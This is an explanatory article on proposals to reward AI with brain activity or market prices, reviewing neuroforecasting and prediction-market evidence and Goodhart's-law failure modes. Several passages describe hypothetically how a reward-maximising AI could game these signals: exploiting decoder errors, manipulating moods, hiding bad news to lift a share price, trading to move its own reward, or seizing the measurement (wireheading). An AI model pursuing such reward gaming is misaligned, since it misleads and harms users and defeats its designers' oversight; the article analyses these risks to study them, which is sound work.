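# Brain signals and market prices as AI objectives: what happens when an AI maximises them

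## What does it mean to reward an AI with brain activity or a market price?

An AI that serves people needs to find out what they want or what is good for them. Asking them, through surveys and ratings, gives unreliable answers. Recordings of brain activity, or market prices on which people have staked their own money, might give better ones.

The *target* is what designers want an AI to promote. They can't program a target such as "what people want" directly, so they substitute a measured quantity, the *signal*, which here is either a market price or a number computed from brain activity. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* for each, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*, and *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*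 (2023) describes reward as the feedback the system uses to tune that policy. Chatbot developers usually get the reward from human raters, who compare or score answers. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is trained to get high predicted ratings. The proposals discussed here would replace or supplement the raters with brain signals or market prices.

### The case against surveys and ratings

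People often misreport what they want. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) collects the main complaints about relying on people's preferences. What people say they prefer differs from what they do, a gap that psychologists have discussed since the 1930s. People also want things because they are misinformed, and they adjust their wants to their circumstances, so a person with few options may report being content with them. Economists have also found in experiments that people usually say they would pay more for a product than they do pay when the purchase is binding.

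Ratings also convey little information, because a rater typically puts one answer above another without recording how much better it is or why. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ratings capture only part of the process by which people value things. Some people can hardly give ratings at all. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, had in mind patients with motor neurone disease, who may know exactly what they want but be unable to say or type it.

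These are good reasons to distrust surveys, but they give less reason to trust brain signals or prices, because several of them apply there too. Li's criticisms cover choices as well as statements, since people act under constraints, trade one value against another, and contradict themselves. Li cites a pair of decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Prices have the same problem because they result from people's choices. There is also no obvious reason why a brain scan would reveal wants that a person gave up years ago. Li's own remedy is to record the reasons and context behind preferences and to involve the communities affected, which is very different from building a better sensor.

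### Who has proposed brains and prices instead

Much of the early interest in brains came from people discussing AI safety on internet forums. They started from coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The LessWrong post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* proposes that researchers work out how humans make choices, idealise that decision procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. The post calls the first step "a problem in cognitive neuroscience" and criticises proposals to leave it to simulated humans. *Neuroscience and Alignment* also argues for decoding human values "directly from the source", because the brain is the only working example of a system that has them.

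Readers of that second post raised two objections that still stand. The first was that somebody has to decide which of the brain's many computations count as values, and looking at the brain does not settle it. The second was that biology and social surroundings constantly shape human moral reasoning, as a hole shapes a puddle, so the reasoning may change if the surroundings do.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) similarly proposed affective neuroscience, the study of emotion in the brain, as a foundation for describing human values to machines. In all these proposals, people study neuroscience and build on what they learn, but no AI is rewarded according to signals from a live brain. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* comes closer. It suggests, among other things, giving the AI a richer approval signal by training it on a recording of how a person reacts instead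 of a yes or no. The post calls its proposals very sketchy and leaves open whether a recording would work better than asking the person for a score from 1 to 10.

Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology firm in Lausanne, goes all the way and calls the method "reinforcement learning from human brain". The argument is that everything a person writes or rates originates in the brain, so brain activity must contain at least as much information as the rating, and a recording might capture some of the surplus. In Donoso's formula, training pushes the average of this sum as high as possible:

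r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is a request and y the AI's answer. The term r is the ordinary score that a model of human ratings gives the answer. B is a number derived from brain activity linked to valuation, recorded while a person judges the answer, and α sets how much it counts. The last term penalises the policy π for drifting from an earlier version, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Whenever α is above zero, the AI is rewarded for brain activity. Donoso offers this as a supplement to ratings and reports no experiment with it. Brain data may well become more plentiful. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, Bain, McCay and Singh (2026) expect advanced neurotechnology to yield more of it, along with better brain models, which AI researchers could then use.

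The argument for using market prices is that traders who are wrong lose money. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government based on this idea, in which "we would vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, to be calculated after the fact, and speculators' bets show which policies they expect to raise it. *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* points out that this resembles an AI, because in both cases people write down a number and set a powerful, indifferent optimiser to maximise it.

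In finance, developers have already replaced human raters with prices. Yang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *FinGPT*, proposed "Reinforcement Learning on Stock Prices" as a substitute for human feedback. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, trained a language model to choose among 40 trading indicators and rewarded it mainly for the resulting portfolio's return above a benchmark. They describe this as replacing "subjective human preferences" with financial signals. The users of these systems want profit, which a return measures fairly directly. Claiming that a share price measures what people in general want is a much bigger step. Even futarchy does not make that claim, since voters define welfare and the market supplies only a forecast.

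### What the instruments and exchanges record

Three ways of recording brain activity without surgery matter most here. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the brain's electrical activity. It registers changes within milliseconds, but the skull and scalp blur the signal, which makes its source hard to locate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood flow and oxygenation. It can locate these changes to within a few millimetres, but they lag neural activity by several seconds. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, by shining light through the skull, but it reaches only the surface of the brain. The ratings below follow Donoso's comparison.

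| | EEG | fMRI | fNIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | electrical activity | blood flow and oxygenation | blood oxygenation |
| Precision in time | high | low | medium |
| Precision in space | low | high | low to medium |
| Reach | cortex (outer layer) | whole brain | surface of the cortex |
| Wearable | yes | no | yes |
| Cost | low | high | medium |

Rewarding an AI with brain activity all day is difficult because the ventral striatum, which neuroscientists associate with the prediction of reward, lies deep in the brain. An fMRI scanner can measure its activity, but the person has to lie still inside the machine. A headset that someone could wear at home records mostly the cortex, so software has to infer activity in the rest of the brain.

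That software also has to be trained. Zhang and colleagues showed ten volunteers computer-generated pictures while a 64-channel EEG cap took 1,000 readings a second. The volunteers marked each picture "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied", and the researchers trained decoders to predict those marks from the EEG. The best decoder was right about 81% of the time. The decoders therefore learned from self-report, which is what the brain signal might replace. The researchers also discarded every trial in which a volunteer's two ratings of the same picture disagreed, and those are the cases where a better source than self-report would help most.

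Prices come in several kinds as well:

- A *share price* is what traders currently pay for a slice of a company. It reflects, among other things, the profits they expect.
- A *prediction market* trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 changes hands at 30 cents, people read the price as roughly a 30% chance.
- A *decision market* sets up one such market for each option and uses the prices to choose. A city might open a market on commuting times if it builds a bus lane and another on commuting times if it does not, then follow the better forecast and cancel the bets on the road not taken. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* applies the idea on a small scale, to choosing research projects for a programme called MARS.

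### From the AI's action to its reward

A brain signal from a headset and a price from a stock exchange reach an AI through the same kind of steps, and at each step the AI might find a way to increase the number it receives as a reward.

1. **The AI acts.** It shows a picture, writes a message, places a trade or recommends a policy. It can pick whichever action raises the signal, useful or not.
2. **The world changes.** A person sees something new, a company does something different, traders read fresh news. The AI can bring about a real improvement, or only the appearance of one.
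3. **People respond.** Neurons fire in one brain, or a crowd of traders buys and sells. The AI can alter a person's mood or tastes, and in a market it can join the crowd and trade.
4. **An instrument or exchange records the response.** The AI can interfere with electrodes or data feeds, or with the record that settles what a contract pays.
5. **Software turns the record into reward.** The AI can exploit the decoder's mistakes or, with enough access, overwrite the result. Taking control of the measurement in this way goes by the name of wireheading.

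The designers intended only the real improvement. What the AI can reach determines how many of the other routes are open. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, the AI can change only the pictures. A generator draws a picture from a written prompt, the person looks at it, and the decoder outputs a probability that the person is satisfied. If the probability is 0.5 or above, the system keeps the picture. Otherwise, a language model rewrites the prompt and the generator draws again, until a picture passes or the rounds run out. This is a *closed loop*, in which the AI's output changes the signal and the signal changes the AI's next output.

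Some market designs allow bettors to influence the outcome. *we are peacecraft ai* proposes "coordination markets", in which people bet on rival drafts of a project, such as a housing development, and the contracts settle once one of the drafts is built and open to tenants. The bets serve partly to show which draft already has support, so a rich bettor can slightly influence the outcome, at the risk of losing the stake.

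### Evidence or objective

A film studio might record volunteers' brain activity as they watch two finished trailers, then use the recordings as evidence of which one held their attention better and release that one. If a video app records a subscriber's brain activity at home and chooses every clip to increase the same measure of attention, that measure has become the app's objective. Market prices can also serve as either evidence or an objective. A farmer who looks up the price of wheat before deciding what to sow uses it as evidence. An AI that writes a company's announcements and earns reward whenever the share price rises has the price as its objective, and it can earn that reward by announcing good products or by hiding bad news.

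If the studio's equipment exaggerates the appeal of a trailer, the studio has made a mistake and would want to know. But if the app finds a clip that produces the brain response without the enjoyment, it has still met its objective. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) presents evidence that brain scans can predict choices. Such evidence concerns the studio's use of a signal and doesn't automatically carry over to the app's.

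National income per person is a fairly good indicator of how a country is doing, but it counts only paid work. The discussion under *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* points out that it would therefore rise if two parents stopped looking after their own children and paid each other to look after the other's. Hardly anyone does this while national income is merely a statistic, but strong pressure to raise the number would make such swaps worthwhile, which is the kind of failure that Goodhart's law describes.

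The same data can go from being evidence to being part of an AI's objective without much notice. In one paper, Yang and colleagues label news items positive, negative or neutral by how the share price moved afterwards. Those labels are evidence, since the moves have already happened. They then propose the price as a reward. The same shift happens with Donoso's formula, because B need not come from a live recording. A model fitted to old recordings can predict it for answers that no human has seen. The recordings are evidence about how people responded, but they become part of the AI's objective once it trains to raise the prediction.

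An AI can be trained on an objective without a closed loop, or run in a closed loop without training. Jiang and colleagues calculated their rewards from historical prices, which the model's picks could not move. Zhang and colleagues never trained their generator on the brain signal, but their system kept producing pictures until one scored high enough, and a picture can pass that test because the person likes it or because the decoder is wrong. This search for outputs that raise the signal is a form of *optimisation pressure*, though a gentle one, with only a handful of pictures and a fixed threshold. An AI that trades live, with enough money to move the price that determines its reward, would have both optimisation pressure and a closed loop.

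## How much do brain activity and prices reveal when nobody is trying to raise them?

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues tested whether a brain scan can show what someone wants before the person has decided anything. Volunteers looked at pictures of snacks in an fMRI scanner, and only later chose between them. If they had been choosing during the scan, they would also have been comparing options and getting ready to press a button, and software might have learned to recognise that activity instead of the wanting. The researchers worked out how the scans related to the later choices, then used that relationship to predict choices among new snacks and choices by new people. The predictions beat chance by enough that the researchers called the method feasible, but they did not claim it was precise.

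*Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) used brain scans to predict which of two food packages people would choose. The predictions were right at most 61.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An AI that chose for people this way would pick the wrong option about four times in ten. The striatum was more active for packages that people preferred, but the successful predictions came from activity in a frontal region and a region involved in vision. Brain activity can therefore predict a choice without measuring how much someone wants the thing.

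The EEG decoders of Zhang and colleagues were right more often, but their volunteers had to judge every picture.

### Forecasting a crowd from thirty brains

A scan of one person is noisy, but averaging over a few dozen people cancels out much of the noise. Researchers can then try to forecast what a much larger group will do, which they call *neuroforecasting*. Much of this work concerns the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the ventral striatum. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which accumbens activity forecast the downloads of new songs two years later and the extra sales from advertisements.

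Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested brain scans from two older experiments against new groups of people online. In one experiment, volunteers in the scanner saw 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and decided whether to fund each, knowing that one randomly drawn decision would be carried out. In the other, they watched 32 YouTube clips and could skip the rest of a clip after the first few seconds. The researchers used brain activity from the first four seconds of each item, before the volunteers could respond. One online panel chose between pairs of the film projects, and another watched 15 seconds of each clip and said whether they would keep watching.

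| | Film projects | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the analysis | 32 | 33 |
| Online panel | 2,956 | 992 |
| Variation in popularity explained by volunteers' choices | 10% | under 1% |
| Explained by brain activity | 25% | 22% |
| Explained by both together | 31% | 23% |

The forecasts depended on activity in the accumbens. A film project that produced accumbens activity one standard deviation above average was about 0.66 standard deviations more popular with the panel, and the figure for clips was 0.51. The researchers also measured the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that they associate with weighing an option against one's own circumstances. Its activity helped predict what each volunteer chose but did not forecast the panel's choices.

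They then sorted the panels by how closely people's age, education and other circumstances matched those of the volunteers. For the film projects, the volunteers' choices predicted those of the most similar quarter of the panel but not the least similar quarter, while accumbens activity predicted both about equally well. For the clips, the volunteers' choices predicted neither quarter, while accumbens activity again predicted both. Resampling the data suggested that brain activity from 20 to 25 volunteers would be enough for a forecast.

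Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value that person *i* sees in option *o* into two parts:

U(i, o) = V_shared(o) + V_own(i, o)

Two people might feel equally drawn to a film about mountaineering, but one of them has just lost a job and keeps the money. The attraction is the shared part, and the worry about money is that person's own part. On this account, the accumbens mostly reflects the shared part, an early emotional response, and each person's own reasons come in afterwards. Consistent with this, the volunteers' accumbens responses resembled one another more than their prefrontal responses did.

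This is useful to a film distributor, who only needs to know how many people will be attracted to a film. It is a drawback for an AI that is supposed to serve each person, because the signal that carries over best between people leaves out personal circumstances such as a job loss, a diet or plans for next year. If the target is what people want after thinking about it, accumbens activity occurs too early to measure that.

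The evidence is also limited by its small samples of 36 projects and 32 clips. The researchers chose clips that differed widely in how long people watched them and how exciting their preview images were, which makes a correlation easier to find than among clips that are all popular. The most serious weakness is that the "markets" were online panels, whose preferences were only weakly correlated with what had happened on the real sites (0.12 for the film projects and 0.24 for the clips, neither statistically significant). A good forecast of the panel's preferences may therefore not be a good forecast of what happens on Kickstarter or YouTube.

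### Forecasting share prices

*When Brain Beats Behavior* points out that people on most of these websites don't try to outguess one another as traders do. Shares are a harder test, because any pattern that traders notice tends to disappear as they trade on it. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) scanned people with no professional experience of investing, most of them students at Stanford. Participants saw the recent price history of a real but unnamed company, decided whether to bet a dollar that the price would rise the next day, and then learned whether it had. Each participant did this for ten days of prices from each of 14 companies.

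In the first experiment, with 34 people, accumbens activity predicted whether the price would rise, although the volunteers' own bets did not. But the shares in that experiment tended to fall after a rise and rise after a fall, which might have helped the forecast. So the researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran a second experiment with 39 people and shares chosen to avoid such patterns. In that experiment, accumbens activity did not predict whether the price would rise (p = 0.96).

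In both experiments, activity in the anterior insula, a region that researchers link to arousal and uncertainty, was higher just before a price changed direction. Stallen and colleagues trained software on insula activity and the previous day's price movement in one experiment, tested it on the other, and then swapped the two. Its predictions of the next movement were correct 58% of the time in one test, which was not significantly better than chance, and 66% in the other. The 66% was for the shares that tended to reverse, where the previous day's movement is already a useful clue. The insula result deserves more trust than the accumbens result, but it concerns changes of direction, so an AI rewarded for insula activity would be rewarded for something closer to unease than to a rising price.

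### What accumbens activity might stand for

Neuroscientists have several accounts of accumbens activity, and an AI that maximised it would do different things depending on which is right. The activity would make a fairly good reward if it went up only when people were getting what they wanted.

One candidate is *expected value*, how good the person thinks the coming thing will be. An AI could raise that by making promises.

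Another is *reward prediction error*, the gap between what someone gets and what they expected. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons, which send signals to the striatum, in monkeys that received drops of juice. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once a light regularly announced the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice, and when the promised juice failed to come, their firing dipped. Learning theorists write the error as δ and the expectation as V, and assume that each experience moves the expectation part of the way towards the reward r:

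δ = r − V, and then V becomes V + ηδ

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose someone who at first expects nothing gets a meal worth 8 every day, and η is one half. The daily prediction errors are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and they add up to 16. After a couple of weeks the person is still eating just as well, but the error is practically zero. A system rewarded for prediction error would then get almost nothing for continuing to serve good meals.

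An AI maximising a dopamine-based signal might do better by being unreliable. Dopamine neurons fire slowly when nothing is happening, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down, and a signal based on them may understate disappointments. If a person expects a meal worth 5 and gets either 10 or 0 with equal probability, the prediction errors are +5 and −5. If disappointments register at only half strength, the signal averages +1.25 per meal, while a dependable meal worth 5 produces a signal of zero. Slot machines pay out on much the same principle. It is also unclear how closely fMRI follows dopamine, since the scanner measures blood oxygenation.

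The third distinction comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who separated *wanting* from *liking*. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in this part of the brain will starve even with food in front of them, but they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues. They seem to like the sugar without wanting it. Some people with addictions show the reverse, craving a drug they hardly enjoy any more. If accumbens activity mostly tracks wanting, an AI that maximised it would score well with users who can't stop watching, whether or not they enjoy it.

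Activity in the striatum can also reflect *salience*, which is how much something stands out, whether it is good or bad. An AI could increase this activity with loud noises and alarming headlines.

Stallen and colleagues found that accumbens activity went up when volunteers won money. When volunteers had declined to bet, they neither gained nor lost money, but the activity still went up if the price fell and down if the price rose. That looks more like a comparison with what might have been than like pleasure in having money. An AI could produce the same response by showing people the accidents they had narrowly missed.

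### Reverse inference

When researchers see activity in a region and conclude that the person was feeling or thinking a particular thing, they are making a *reverse inference*. Brain imaging experiments usually go the other way: the researchers give people something to do and see which regions become active. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argued that the reverse step is weak whenever many mental processes activate the same region. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

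P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Poldrack analysed a database of published experiments and found that activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in speech, raised the probability that a task involved language from 50% to only about 69%.

How much a rise in brain activity reveals about a mental process depends on how common that process was to begin with. Suppose that accumbens activity rises for 80% of the clips that a person enjoys and for 40% of the clips that merely surprise them. If a video app shows equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the rises come from clips the person enjoys. If only one clip in ten is enjoyable and the rest are merely surprising, less than one-fifth do. Because the app decides which clips to show, an AI that selects clips for accumbens activity could change what that activity is evidence of without any change in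 the person's brain.

Several replies defend reverse inference. Florian Hutzler pointed out in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014) that researchers know what task the person was doing, and that averaging over every task in a database makes the inference look weaker than it is for that particular task. Activity that is ambiguous in general might be quite informative when the person is deciding whether to buy chocolate. Edouard Machery argued in *In Defense of Reverse Inference* (2014) that researchers should compare hypotheses by how likely each makes the observed activity. Both replies are reasonable for a well-designed experiment, but they help less with an AI that can do almost anything to raise the signal, because nobody can list the tasks or hypotheses in advance.

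Poldrack and others have also moved towards decoding whole patterns of activity using large databases, which can show how selective a pattern is. Genevsky and colleagues used one such database, Neurosynth, but only to check that the regions they measured were the ones other researchers call the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex. This check doesn't show what the activity in those regions meant.

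Neuroforecasters can reply that they don't need to know what the brain activity means. If the activity forecasts downloads, a record company can use the forecast whether the listeners felt joy, craving or surprise. But an AI rewarded for the activity would produce whichever of those states was easiest.

### How often prediction markets are right

Prediction markets are easier to check than brain signals because every contract eventually pays out or doesn't. A market is *well calibrated* if its prices match how often events happen, so that about 30% of contracts trading at 30 cents on the dollar pay out. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a constant price of 30 cents is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore also score individual forecasts, for instance by the squared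 difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Lower scores are better. The constant price averages 0.21, while a forecaster who was always certain and right would get 0.

Economists have long argued that prices in betting and prediction markets can serve as probability forecasts, because they pool what many traders know. The best-documented error in these prices is the *favourite–longshot bias*, in which bettors usually pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites a study that found this bias in 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange. But the bias is reversed in some betting on baseball and ice hockey. Errors in sports markets also don't simply shrink as the event approaches.

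Pricing errors can depend heavily on timing. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examines bets on each day's maximum temperature on Polymarket, a rival exchange. Well in advance, traders mainly overpaid for unlikely temperatures. In the last 12 hours, they overpaid for likely ones, and by nearly ten times as much. Yet the forecasts became more accurate overall as the hottest part of the day approached. A simple statistical correction of the prices brought no significant improvement. This preprint covers only one type of bet, and weather contracts were already known to have larger pricing errors than other major categories on Polymarket, so it is weak evidence about prediction markets in general.

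*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares the two exchanges by subject, time remaining and size of trade, and warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades went with more compressed prices (prices too close to the middle), although people who bet large sums might be expected to know more. Researchers disagree about what causes the favourite–longshot bias. Bettors may enjoy risk, misjudge small probabilities or know less than the people they trade with, or the rules of the market may be responsible. A designer therefore has to study a particular market before trying to correct its prices.

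Researchers can also test calibration only on events that somebody can check. They can check bets on the temperature with a thermometer, but they can't test a share price as a measure of human wants in the same way, because no instrument measures what people want.

### Whose wants go into a price

A survey usually counts each person once, while a market counts money. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz worked out a simple case in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). Suppose that a trader has wealth w and thinks an event has probability q, that the contract costs p, and that the trader values each extra dollar less the richer they are, in proportion to 1/w. The trader will buy

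x = w (q − p) / [p (1 − p)]

contracts, or bet against the event if x is negative. Since every purchase needs a seller, the amounts must add up to zero over all traders, and they do so when

p = Σ w q / Σ w

The price is then the average belief, weighted by wealth. If ten people with $100 each think a new bus lane has a 20% chance of cutting journey times, and one person with $9,000 puts the chance at 70%, the market price is 65 cents. The unweighted average of their estimates is about 25%.

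The same price can reflect different beliefs, depending on traders' attitudes to risk. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), Charles Manski considered traders who have equal budgets, don't mind risk and stake everything they have. He showed that at a price of 60 cents, 60% of them must think the event is more than 60% likely and the rest must think it less likely, so their average belief could be anywhere between 36% and 84%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argued that under more realistic assumptions the price is usually fairly close to the average belief. Their argument makes prices more credible as forecasts, but traders with more money still influence the price more.

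Some traders also buy contracts as insurance. A farmer might pay 15 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the harvest fails, even if the chance of failure is only 10%, because a dollar is worth more in a bad year. The price is then higher than the probability, although nobody has made a mistake. Share prices include a similar adjustment for risk. If investors become more nervous, they pay less for the same expected profits, so an AI rewarded for the share price loses reward even though the company is serving its customers as well as before.

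A price is also set by the people who are close to changing their minds, whom economists call *marginal* traders. If a medicine costs $10, a buyer who would have paid $10.50 and a buyer who would have paid $5,000 each add one sale at $10, so the price reveals little about how much the second buyer needs the medicine. Somebody who needs it just as badly but has only $4 doesn't buy it, so no purchase reflects that need. Things that nobody trades, such as a quiet street, a friendship or time with one's children, have no price. They affect prices only indirectly, as when houses on the quiet street sell for more.

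Under Hanson's futarchy, voters could put some of these things back into the measure of welfare. People with money to bet would still determine the forecast, and using it to make decisions raises further problems.

### Measured with nobody pushing

In both the brain forecasts and the price forecasts, nobody was choosing the pictures, clips or events to raise the brain activity or the price. Film-makers wrote the Kickstarter pages to attract backers, but they had no access to the backers' brain scans. Volunteers saw a fixed list of projects, and no system rewrote a project because the first version had produced little activity in the accumbens. The share prices came from 2015, the year before the scans, so nothing done in the scanner could move them. Traders on Polymarket can move the price of a contract on tomorrow's temperature, but their trades don't change the temperature.

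Requests for small loans that include a photograph of a happy face produce more accumbens activity, and lenders are more likely to fund them. Genevsky and colleagues describe such findings as possible levers for intervention. A borrower who knew this could add a smile to the photograph without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

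## Why does a reliable signal fail when it is maximised?

Even if borrowers who smile in their photographs did repay their loans more often, a lender could rely on the smile only until borrowers found out and all started smiling. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this pattern in British monetary policy. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call this Goodhart's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly warned that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more people will try to corrupt it.

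Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways the link between a signal and its target can break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They don't discuss brain recordings or share prices, but each kind of failure is easy to imagine in both.

### Four ways for the link to break

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates will usually play less well than their height suggests. If a film studio tests fifty trailers and releases the one with the highest EEG score, luck probably accounts for part of that score. Its volunteers may have slept well, for example. If a city opens decision markets on fifty bus routes and builds the one with the best forecast, traders who happened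 to be too optimistic probably raised that forecast.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when an AI reaches situations unlike those in which people checked the signal. A wind gauge may work well in a breeze but read too low in a hurricane. An EEG decoder trained on ordinary pictures could be just as unreliable on the strange, flickering images a generator might produce after thousands of attempts. A 5% rise in a share price often follows good news about the company, but a twentyfold rise in a month is more likely to come from a speculative craze. Sometimes the relationship between the signal and what it is meant to measure changes at the extremes. In other cases, the designers' formula was always too simple, but its error was too small to notice in the ordinary range.

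*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone sees that two things go together and raises one of them in a way that doesn't affect the other, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A good meal smells good, and the smell may raise activity in the accumbens before the first bite. An AI that releases the smell gets the brain response without improving the meal. Similarly, a successful drug trial leads to an announcement, which raises the share price. An AI that writes a glowing announcement about a mediocre trial gets the higher price without a better drug. An AI with enough access could bypass the smell and the announcement and take control of the measurement itself.

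*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras. If advertisers learn that a video app ranks clips by brain response, they will fill their clips with whatever produces it. A landowner who would profit from a new bus lane can buy contracts that forecast shorter journeys, and treat any loss on the bets as a cost of getting the lane built. An AI can also become the adversary if it works out how the designers compute its signal.

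According to *Embedded Agency*, these problems tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A designer who tests a weak system may therefore see nothing worse than noise.

### Picking the highest score

The effect of noise is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the signal M for a video clip be the clip's value to the viewer, G, plus noise Z that has nothing to do with the value:

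M = G + Z

Assume that G and Z both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Then the average value of the clips whose signal is m, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive it, is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(Z)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If value and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A clip that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, so half of the apparent gain is real. In the experiment on film projects by Genevsky and colleagues, brain activity explained 25% of the variation in popularity. If the rest had been noise of this kind, a quarter of any selected gain would have been real.

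This is disappointing but not dangerous. Value still goes up whenever the signal goes up, so picking from more clips never does any harm.

A designer who knows how noisy the signal is can correct for this by shrinking each score towards the average. When every option is equally noisy, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same clip still wins and people only expect less of it. The correction helps more when some scores are noisier than others. A decision market with five traders makes larger errors than one with five hundred, so the highest raw price will too often come from a market with few traders. *Embedded Agency* gives an extreme example, in which a value close to zero has either 10 added to it or 10 subtracted from it. A reading of 9.3 then almost certainly means that the true value is −0.7. Such corrections are often too hard to compute, and they are only as good as the designer's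 assumptions about the noise.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed noise is hardly ever more than a few times its typical size. When errors have a *heavy tail*, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so enormous errors are rare but still too likely to ignore.

Imagine two brain decoders. One has normally distributed noise with the same variance as the value, as above. The other reads 999 clips in every 1,000 perfectly, but on the remaining clip a glitch adds a huge number. That number varies widely and is unrelated to the clip's value. An AI picks the clip with the highest signal. The table gives the average value of the winner, in standard deviations above an average clip.

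| Clips to choose from | Decoder with normal noise | Decoder with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Anyone who compared the two decoders on a hundred clips would choose the one with the glitch. But among 10,000 clips there are about ten glitches, and the clip with the largest one gets the highest score. On average, that clip is no better than one picked at random.

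*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for selecting every option whose signal exceeds a threshold. If the signal's errors are independent of the options' value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but their tail is lighter than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error matters. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

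Some of the signals proposed for AI are more exposed to this problem than others. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed. Raw EEG can also contain extreme values, since a blink or a loose electrode may produce a much larger voltage than the brain does. The decoder of Zhang and colleagues, however, outputs a probability between 0 and 1, and a contract that pays a dollar should not trade for more than a dollar. A ceiling like this limits the damage. If every glitch in the example had been the same size, the AI would at least have chosen the best of about ten glitchy clips, worth about 1.5. A lower limit can cause harm, though. If a trading AI's reward cannot fall below some floor, the AI has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

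### Penalising the AI for changing its behaviour

Developers of chatbots usually try to contain errors in the reward by penalising the AI for drifting from an earlier policy, as the last term in Donoso's formula does. On average, that term comes to β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two policies:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum is over all possible answers y. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave.

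Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. Such a policy raises the total probability of answers that score above a very large reward t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average.

Suppose one answer in a trillion scores more than a million. A new policy gives such answers once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. The people using it notice almost no change, for better or worse. This doesn't work if rewards follow a normal distribution, because answers scoring above a threshold t are then so rare that making them common enough to raise the average by the same amount requires more and more divergence as t grows.

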